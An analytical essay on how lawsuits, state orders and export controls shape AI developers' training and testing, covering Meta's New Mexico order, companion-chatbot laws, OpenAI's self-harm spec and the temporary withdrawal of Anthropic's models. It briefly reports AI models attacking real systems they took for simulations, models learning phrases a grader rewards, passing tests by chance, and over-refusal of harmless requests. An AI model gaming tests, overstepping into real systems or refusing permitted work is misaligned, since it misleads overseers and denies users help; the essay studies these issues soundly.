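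Under the order, Meta must stop users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and stop adults from prompting the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that the judge was impatient with Meta's argument that people weren't using the chatbots as intended, after the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools.

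Meta could comply with the New Mexico order by retraining the chatbots, filtering their answers or keeping teenagers away from them. It had already begun to restrict teenagers' access. Shortly before a trial in Los Angeles, it announced that they would lose access to its AI characters until it had an updated version, though they could still use its general assistant (Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta*). The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the measures, and Meta plans to appeal (PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026)). The order's immediate effect on training is therefore probably small.

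The requests that Biedscheid refused matter more for training objectives. The state wanted Meta to redesign its recommendation algorithms, which he had found contributed to teenagers' excessive use. He called the proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." He thought they would interfere too much with the business and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for other people's posts.

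By contrast, he was willing to order limits that anyone could check. Meta may not send teenagers push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or let them spend more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. It must also improve its detection rate for child sexual abuse material by at least 5% within five years. Meta will report its own starting rate, so the target's value depends on whether someone checks that rate.

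A state that asked a court to change a chatbot's rewards could expect similar objections about vagueness. The objection under Section 230 should be weaker, since a chatbot's answer isn't another user's post. The First Amendment question is open. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that ruling was preliminary.

### Companion-chatbot laws

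California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. When they know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

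Operators must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They must publish the details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

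The three-hour reminder is the most precise of these duties, but it has the least to do with training because a timer can display it. OpenAI had introduced break reminders in August 2025, before the law passed. The suicide protocol has more to do with training, because a developer may have to change how the model answers. But the law doesn't specify how many unsafe answers are too many, or how to test for them. A company that wants to do the minimum could publish a protocol and add a filter that displays a crisis line, without changing the rewards used in training.

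New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on reminders and suicidal users. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $5.5 million a year. OpenAI takes in that much in under an hour, but it would be a serious sum for a small companion app.

More demands of this kind are likely. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the Meta settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already drafting a bill to extend child safety protections to chatbots in New Mexico.

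### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it couldn't quickly establish every user's nationality.

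The letter put pressure on researchers much more directly than a fine would. As written, it barred a foreign researcher at Anthropic from using a model they might have helped train, unless the government granted a licence. It also immediately stopped the company from selling its best products, without the years of litigation that usually delay a decision's effect. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

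Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In late June the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

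Accounts differ on what Anthropic changed in return. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Eighteen days is enough time to tighten a filter or do more post-training, but public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic changed a training reward. Other developers would have trouble learning from the case because they can't tell which fault to fix in their own models to avoid a similar letter.

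### Do precise demands change more than vague duties?

Several of these cases suggest that fines, settlements and government orders do change what companies do. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave OpenAI a list of demands with deadlines and kept ChatGPT out of Italy until the company had met most of them. Copyright law allows damages for each pirated book, and Anthropic started buying books instead. In New Mexico, the judge granted requests with measurable requirements but refused to order Meta to redesign its algorithms.

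However, the precise demands were also easier to meet. Meta can hide a like count without deciding what its feed should value, and Anthropic could buy the same books it had pirated. It would be much harder to make a chatbot comforting without making people dependent on it, however clearly a law described the goal. We therefore can't use these cases to separate the effect of a precise demand from the effect of a simple one. The New Mexico ruling is also limited as evidence because it shows what one judge was willing to order, and Meta has yet to carry out most of it.

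The Commerce Department's letter suggests that a high and immediate cost can matter more than precision about what to fix. The licence requirement was clear, and Anthropic withdrew the models at once even though the government didn't publish what the company had to fix. The theory also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's decision to reward GPT-5 for avoiding sycophancy, because no fine, settlement or order had required it.

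Ten cases are too few to settle the question, and they weren't a random sample. Orders and public settlements leave documents, but a company that changes a reward after a quiet warning from its lawyers may leave no public record. It is also easier to tell whether a precise demand worked. For example, anyone can check whether a required notice appears. Most of the companies also faced several pressures at once. When Character.AI excluded minors, it faced lawsuits, a new state law, a federal bill and bad publicity, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

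A fairer test would need a precise demand about the model's behaviour. For example, a court could order Meta to keep its chatbots' romantic replies to fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations with teenage accounts. If an independent tester ran 30,000 suitable conversations and found no romantic replies, the court could be about 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. The limit would give the training team a target without requiring the judge to choose reward weights. Meta could still meet it with a filter, so the order would change training only if retraining worked better or cost less.

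Meta's age-estimation thresholds will provide a partial test when they take effect in 2027. They set a measurable standard for a trained model, and an auditor will have access to the data. But the model estimates users' ages, which is a much narrower task than deciding what to tell them.

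## When does legal pressure make training or testing worse?

The Raines' suit probably sped up OpenAI's work on safeguards, but fear of lawsuits can also make a developer's practices worse. A company might publish less about how its models should behave, record fewer risks, refuse harmless requests, or train a model to pass whichever test a regulator uses. The effect on publishing is the easiest to study, because the Raines have built much of their case on a few published sentences about suicide.

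### Three versions of OpenAI's self-harm rule

The *First Amended Complaint* compares OpenAI's instructions from July 2022, May 2024 and February 2025.

| Version | What it told the model to do | How the Raines read it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 Model Spec | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and don't change or quit the conversation; never encourage or enable self-harm | Keep the user talking, whatever happens |
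| February 2025 Model Spec | Follow the same approach in more detail; advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Stop treating suicide as forbidden content |

The 2022 rule was narrower than the Raines suggest. It came from guidelines for ChatGPT's behavior, which Fortune (2023) described as instructions to decline inappropriate requests. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal hasn't asked for content that promotes suicide. The people who trained the model may still have applied the rule broadly, since its word "depicts" could cover a great deal. But if OpenAI started training its models to respond supportively in early 2023, as it says, flat refusals had ended more than a year before the May 2024 spec. OpenAI said this on the day the Raines sued, so old transcripts would be better evidence.

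Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, thinks the 2024 rules contradict each other because they tell the model both to continue the conversation and to avoid enabling self-harm. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, quotes him as saying that if you give a computer contradictory rules, "there are going to be problems".

The February 2025 spec shows how a model can follow both rules. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user asks about ways to die, and the model declines to answer, expresses concern, gives a crisis line and offers to keep talking. The spec also ranks the ban on enabling self-harm above the advice to stay in the conversation, so the ban should take priority if they conflict. The Raines acknowledge the ban in their complaint but argue that OpenAI knew it didn't work in long conversations.

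If ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a farewell letter, as his parents allege, it broke the spec's written rule. The fault could then lie in training, for instance if it rewarded warmth more than caution. The spec can't be used to check this because it doesn't state how much each reward counted.

The Raines also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision of the spec. But the spec can be up to three months ahead of the models, so the new text may not have affected the model he was using. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o during those months. The Raines would need to show which version he used and what OpenAI had trained it to do.

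### The clinical case for continuing to talk

Many clinicians would object to a rule that made a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. A person who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts may also take a refusal as a sign that the subject is shameful.

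The February 2025 spec marks three kinds of reply to a suicidal user as wrong: changing the subject, offering cheerful generalities, and saying that the model isn't a therapist, then referring the user to a crisis line without much sympathy. The last is quite close to what a group of clinicians recommended in an open letter that September. According to the complaint, the clinicians wanted ChatGPT to say immediately that it wasn't human and couldn't provide the support the user needed, then direct the user to a crisis line or someone they trusted.

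Even this letter doesn't support the bare "I can't answer that" of 2022. The clinicians and OpenAI agree that the model should mention human help, but disagree about whether it should keep talking afterwards. The studies of direct questions can't settle this because they involved brief questions in surveys and interviews, whereas the Raines say Adam was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March. A sensible rule could permit a supportive first conversation and still require the model to stop acting as someone's main confidant.

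OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. If the count is right, ChatGPT often followed the instruction to recommend help. The count also suggests that a test should check what the model does after a user ignores several recommendations.

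### Could the suits make specs vaguer?

Publishing the spec has already increased OpenAI's potential liability. According to Ostrovsky, the Raines' lawyers say the amended complaint changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Dated public versions of the spec help them argue that OpenAI made a deliberate choice. They also quote the February 2025 spec's warning that a model might cause harm by following a request for self-harm instructions. OpenAI wrote this to explain why it needed safeguards, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

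Claiming that a spec's limits are complete creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the chapter on limits was intended to cover every reason for the model to refuse a request. The claim helps OpenAI where the chapter bans encouraging self-harm, but it makes any omission look intentional. On jurisdiction, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) argues that a Florida court can hear claims against OpenAI's nonprofit parent partly because the parent publishes the spec.

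There is little sign so far that OpenAI has published less, though a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that it should. Within a week of the amended complaint, OpenAI added detail on delusions and suicide risk, and in December 2025 it added principles for teenagers.

The October 2026 revision is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz found the new version similar in substance to the old one, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Easy examples would also give a plaintiff less to quote, though there is no evidence that lawyers asked for them. The same revision added a precise rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even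 if a task looks like a simulation. This rule addressed the kind of mistake Anthropic's models had made that year when they attacked real systems.

A company can also keep its public spec and put the contested details elsewhere. OpenAI says its spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction. An internal taxonomy could therefore become more permissive without any change to the spec, and outsiders might learn of it only through a leak, as they did with Meta's chatbot rules.

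Independent testing would be harder if developers kept their rules for models secret. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main analysis uses a developer's own model to judge whether another copy of that model has followed the developer's rules. Without published rules, researchers could still look for harmful answers, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had intended those answers.

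Disclosure laws only partly protect this kind of research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without publishing its rules on suicide or flattery. The EU's Code of Practice does ask developers of the most capable models to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, and what it should refuse. The AI Office can then compare these rules with the model's behaviour, but the public may never see the rules.

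Interconnects proposed requiring developers to publish their specs, but doubted that specs would need special liability rules at first, because transparency and audits would be more useful than damages. Requiring every developer to publish would remove the disadvantage of being the only candid one. Courts could still use specs as evidence under existing law, which can also help defendants. For example, OpenAI can point to its written ban on enabling self-harm, whereas a company with no spec would have to find other evidence that it had tried to prevent such answers.

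### Fear of creating evidence

Internal records can be even more damaging than published rules, because the people who wrote them didn't expect outsiders to read them. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read entries from his personal diary to the jury in Elon Musk's case against the company. Less than a month later, the Florida Attorney General's Office quoted the diary in its complaint as evidence that, as early as 2017, executives were planning to make a profit.

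The Raines are also suing up to ten unnamed OpenAI employees. In their complaint, they describe these employees as executives, managers and engineers who helped bypass safety testing or overrode recommendations to delay GPT-4o, and say they will add the names when they learn them. Suing individual employees is one of the most direct ways a lawsuit could reach someone who trains models. It gives people who approve risky launches a reason to keep their names off the record, though a researcher who objects also has a good reason to put the objection in writing.

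Voluntary disclosure can also create legal risk. Bernard and Hendrix found that the October 2026 state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also cite the company's unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Another developer might respond to these suits by admitting and promising less.

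Companies can keep some records out of court by involving lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects work prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company can't hide an existing test result by emailing it to a lawyer. But it may be able to withhold an analysis its lawyers commissioned, and the lawyers may restrict who reads that analysis.

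The best evidence that legal pressure can make safety worse comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and data breach investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Lawyers often directed the investigations to preserve legal privilege. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could see the findings, or avoided having a written report. Preparing the company's legal defense therefore limited what its security staff could learn from a breach. AI developers also investigate complicated software failures, so they could easily do the same.

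In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. The judge held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect those communications. Meta said they were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research. The ruling concerned social media research, so it doesn't show that Meta's lawyers interfered with chatbot tests.

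### When does a company prefer not to know?

A simple calculation shows which tests a company might avoid. Suppose a suspected fault, if it exists, will cost the company $10 million in claims. If the company tests for the fault, finds it and doesn't fix it, the record that it knew will raise the cost to $30 million. The test itself costs almost nothing.

If a company would pay $10 million in claims over a fault it never discovered, but $30 million over one it knew about and didn't fix, its decision to test depends on the price of the repair. If the repair would cost $4 million, the company should test, because fixing the fault is cheaper than paying the claims. If the repair would cost $20 million, the company would rather not test. Once it knew about the fault, it would pay for the repair to avoid the $30 million in claims, but leaving the fault undiscovered would cost only $10 million.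 The higher penalty for known faults therefore discourages a test that would have led to a repair.

Courts can reduce this problem by penalising companies that fail to test. If they award $30 million whenever a company should have found the fault, the company gains nothing from ignorance and will run the test. But a court can do this only if it knows which tests a careful developer would have run, and new kinds of harm may have no accepted standard.

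Repairs raise a similar worry, because a plaintiff might present a safer update as proof that the old model was defective. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases, where plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. The court thought a mass manufacturer would be unlikely to leave a product unrepaired, since that would lead to more injuries and claims. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service could therefore affect whether the Raines can use the October 2025 update against OpenAI. OpenAI released the update anyway, which fits the court's prediction, but one company's behaviour is weak evidence for it.

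### Protecting safety research

Lawsuits can also uncover facts that a company has missed, as the Melton case did at General Motors. The hospitals that Joanna Schwartz studied had become more open about errors while their doctors still faced malpractice claims. This suggests that organisations can be candid despite liability, although hospitals have some legal protections that AI developers lack.

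A 2005 federal law creates a privilege for certain analyses of medical errors that hospitals share with patient safety organisations, but it doesn't cover the original medical records. An equivalent for AI could protect an investigator's theory about why a model had encouraged users to depend on it, while leaving the conversations, test scores and reward weights available to courts. A poorly drawn boundary could let a company label every embarrassing test as protected research.

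Outside researchers who look for dangerous behaviour may break a company's terms of service and lose their accounts or face legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. This could produce evidence even when a company's own staff avoid a subject, but outsiders would still have trouble finding the training reward that caused the behaviour.

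Whistleblower protection makes it harder for a company to hide a known risk. SB 53 already protects some safety staff at frontier developers. In May 2025 US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to prevent retaliation against people who report security flaws or legal violations involving AI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state suits rely partly on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A lawyer who tells a team not to write a risk down can't be sure that the risk will stay secret, and the instruction itself may look bad in court. These protections help much less when no employee knows about a problem because the company avoided the test that would reveal it.

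### Do lawsuits cause needless refusals?

Users may sue over a harmful answer but will almost never sue because a harmless question went unanswered, which gives lawyers a reason to favour refusals. Doctors face a similar imbalance. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that legal reforms that directly limited malpractice liability reduced spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that some of the care had protected doctors more than patients.

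OpenAI's February 2025 spec treats needless refusals as faults. It says the model should explain legal insider trading instead of refusing because the subject sounds criminal, and should help a shopkeeper recognise common shoplifting methods. It also says that when someone asks how to use a chainsaw, telling them to consult a professional isn't enough. That reply might appeal to a lawyer, but it gives a beginner no useful advice.

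Measurements of over-refusal depend heavily on the questions asked. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused 0.07% and 0.23% of harmless requests in its tests, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. In February 2026 the company said Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest over-refusal rate of any recent Claude model. These are a developer's own tests of mostly straightforward requests, so they probably understate over-refusal on sensitive subjects.

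*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers evidently struggle to make a model more cautious only where it should be. But the correlation doesn't show why any developer chose its level of caution.

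None of these measurements links refusals to legal exposure. A researcher could look for a link by tracking refusals on several equally sensitive subjects before and after a major lawsuit about one of them. If the refusal rate for harmless questions rose sharply on that subject but not on the others, the lawsuit would be a plausible cause. Bad publicity would be hard to rule out, since it usually arrives at the same time.

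Commercial pressure also discourages over-refusal. Less than two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, Altman promised to relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Users complain about refusals immediately, while a lawsuit may take years. Defensive refusals are therefore most likely to last where they drive away few customers, as when Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors.

### Training to pass the test

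A test can lose its value when a company has to pass it. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

An AI developer could get a misleading result without cheating by testing many candidates. Suppose a regulator allows at most five harmful answers in 200 conversations, or 2.5%. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If a post-training team produces 20 candidates with this failure rate and their results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one will pass. The team would probably choose a candidate that passed, and might believe it was safer than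 the others.

Training directly on the test makes matters worse, because the model may learn the phrases that a grader rewards, such as a sentence about calling a friend, without otherwise changing its behavior. This resembles symbolic compliance, except that the misleading evidence is a score instead of a policy. OpenAI's old single-turn self-harm test was no longer useful by August 2025. There is no evidence that OpenAI adopted it to satisfy a regulator, but a law that named the test would have made it harder to replace.

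The main remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test conversations | Training on the exact questions | The grader may reward the wrong behaviour, and repeated attempts let a model pass by luck |
| Outside auditors | The developer choosing an easy test or leaving out bad results | An auditor may check only paperwork, or depend on the developer for future work |
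| Monitoring of real use | A model behaving well only in tests | The developer may miss harm that happens offline, and people lose some privacy |

In the example, testing the chosen candidate on 200 new conversations would cut its chance of passing again to 6%. But if the company could submit all 20 candidates to the hidden test, the chance that at least one passed would return to 72%. A regulator would have to limit the number of attempts as well as hide the questions. Publishing test prompts, as *SpecEval* does, makes the work easier to check but also lets developers train on them. Researchers could publish some examples and keep the rest for later tests.

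Monitoring conversations is the best check on whether a test score reflects real use, but it can increase a company's legal risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without stopping it. A company that collects such warnings and ignores them will look worse in court than one that never monitored, which discourages monitoring just as it discourages internal testing. Regulators could counter this by requiring every large developer to monitor a sample of conversations, with strict limits on who reads them and how long the company keeps them.

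Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits will do more to prevent misleading scores if auditors can choose some of the test conversations and see the results for rejected candidate models. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update within days. An annual audit could miss a release like that unless the auditor had the records of every release since the last audit, including models that users can no longer reach.
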